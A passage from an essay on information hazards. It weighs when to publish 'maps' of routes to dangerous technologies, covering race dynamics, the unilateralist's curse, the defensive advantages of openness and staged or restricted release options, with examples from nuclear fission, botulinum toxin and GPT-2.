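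A map can also make a race more decisive by clarifying the remaining steps, even if it doesn't name anyone. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their work on fission. By 1942, better estimates had made the remaining work much more predictable, and the United States was spending far more and working in secret. A precise map to a dangerous technology could have a similar effect.

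However, rivals who can see each other's progress may also find it easier to slow down. In the two earlier models, teams choose their level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep adjusting their speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a steadily improving safety standard. If the risk is high enough, each firm can do better by holding back as long as the other does. Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds.

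Publishing rivals' progress can be useful if they have time to react, and harmful if they are about to rush to finish. How people see their position may also matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people choosing between safe and unsafe development were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A mapmaker who wants to encourage restraint might therefore report whether firms are keeping to a safety standard instead of ranking them by capability.

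### One person is enough to release a map

Suppose several people have each drawn the same hazardous map and have to decide whether to publish it. All of them want to do good, but one person's misjudgement is enough to release it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each person independently has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

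1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In one of their examples, the true value of acting is −1, and each person's estimate of it has a typical error of 1. Each person has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the value is positive. The chance that somebody publishes is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

A mapmaker can allow for this by asking why nobody else has published, and by requiring a larger expected benefit when more people could have done so. A majority vote can also help. If five people vote and their errors are independent, they wrongly release the map only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if any one of them can release it alone. Giving each person a veto would cause the opposite problem. If publishing the map had a true value of +1, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one of the five would wrongly block it. Voting also creates a risk of leaks,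 because all five people have to see the map.

The same logic favours defences because, as Sandberg noted, one willing funder is enough. If five funders each have a 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good defence, the chance that all five do is only about 1 in 10,000. It therefore makes sense to decide jointly whether to release dangerous parts of a map, while letting each funder support clearly protective defences on its own.

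### Why defenders may gain more from openness

People building a defence usually need more help than a small group of attackers, and they can ask for it in public. Clancy notes that they can recruit openly, raise money and invite experts around the world to criticise their work. Attackers, he writes, struggle to recruit because most people don't want to cause mass death. In computer security, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds that defenders greatly outnumber attackers and quickly share what they learn about new methods of attack.

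Clancy's simple model assumes that large organisations can use new capabilities immediately, while small groups have to wait. If the wait is 20 years and the number of capabilities grows by 2 per cent a year, large organisations have about 1.5 times as many as small groups. If growth is 4 per cent, they have 2.2 times as many, so faster science increases their advantage. But if AI gives small groups immediate access to half of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for, the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.4.

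This argument depends on the attackers being small groups, since a hostile government can also recruit and pay specialists. Counting capabilities can also be misleading, because an attacker may need only one very destructive capability.

Secrecy can slow down defenders and keep mistakes from being found. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because there was no treatment, but this also limited the number of laboratories able to develop one. According to Lewis and colleagues, other laboratories that received samples got results that contradicted the claim about the antitoxins. A secret map could contain similar mistakes, and funders could put money into the wrong step for years because of a wrong arrow.

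Secrecy can also leave safety researchers unaware of upcoming developments. In 2023, programs that let a language model plan and carry out a series of tasks surprised many people working on AI safety. One researcher who had expected them warned that if safety researchers keep such ideas private, their colleagues may remain uninformed while developers discuss the same ideas openly.

Some of these drawbacks can outlast the secrecy. Sandberg reports that US government orders to keep patents secret seem to have kept the inventions out of the public domain, but other people also built less on them, even after the government lifted the orders.

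### Choosing what to publish

Mapmakers can choose how much of a map to publish and who sees it. Sharing less, or with fewer people, is safer, but it may not give developers the common knowledge they need to work together.

| What mapmakers release | What it reveals about the threat | Does it create common knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| The full map | Its routes, bottlenecks and likely dates | Yes, among everyone who follows the field |
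| Only the defensive branches | Little directly, though readers may infer some of it | Yes, about what to build, but less about why it is urgent |
| The full map, to a restricted group | Everything, to that group | Only within the group, and only if members know who else has seen it |
| Funding priorities without reasons | Very little | Yes, about where the money is, but not about how the parts fit together |

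Publishing only the defensive branches is probably the best starting point for most threats. Makers of complementary parts can then see what the others need, and outsiders can check the arrows. But a defence may reveal something about the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a detection system can help people evade it, so some defensive nodes may also need to be vague. An obvious gap can be informative too. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

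Restricted circulation suits the parts of a map that are both dangerous and necessary for planning, such as the critical path to the threat. Members of the group should see these parts together, so that each knows the others have them. The group also has to be small to limit leaks. If 50 people have a copy and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak is about 39 per cent. With ten people, it is about 10 per cent. However, a small group will leave out people who could have helped but whom nobody thought to invite.

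Publishing funding priorities without the reasons for them can work when lack of money is the main obstacle. A developer may not need to know why a government wants a certain detector if the government has signed a contract to buy it. But outsiders can't tell whether the priorities follow from a correct map, so a mistake could direct a whole field towards the wrong work.

Mapmakers can also use these options in sequence. They could share a dangerous branch with people building the defence, then publish it once the defence is in use, much as security researchers usually warn a software company before publishing a flaw. The delay may be short if others can repeat the work. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because of possible misuse, and two master's students made and published their own version.

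Some threats have to be made public because people can't avoid a danger they don't know about. Researchers could stop working towards mirror bacteria only after somebody had explained the danger, but the explanation didn't need to list the remaining steps to making them. Mapmakers should decide what to publish before they draw the dangerous branches. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt to hide information can backfire, because a public argument over whether to release it reveals which methods experts consider most dangerous.
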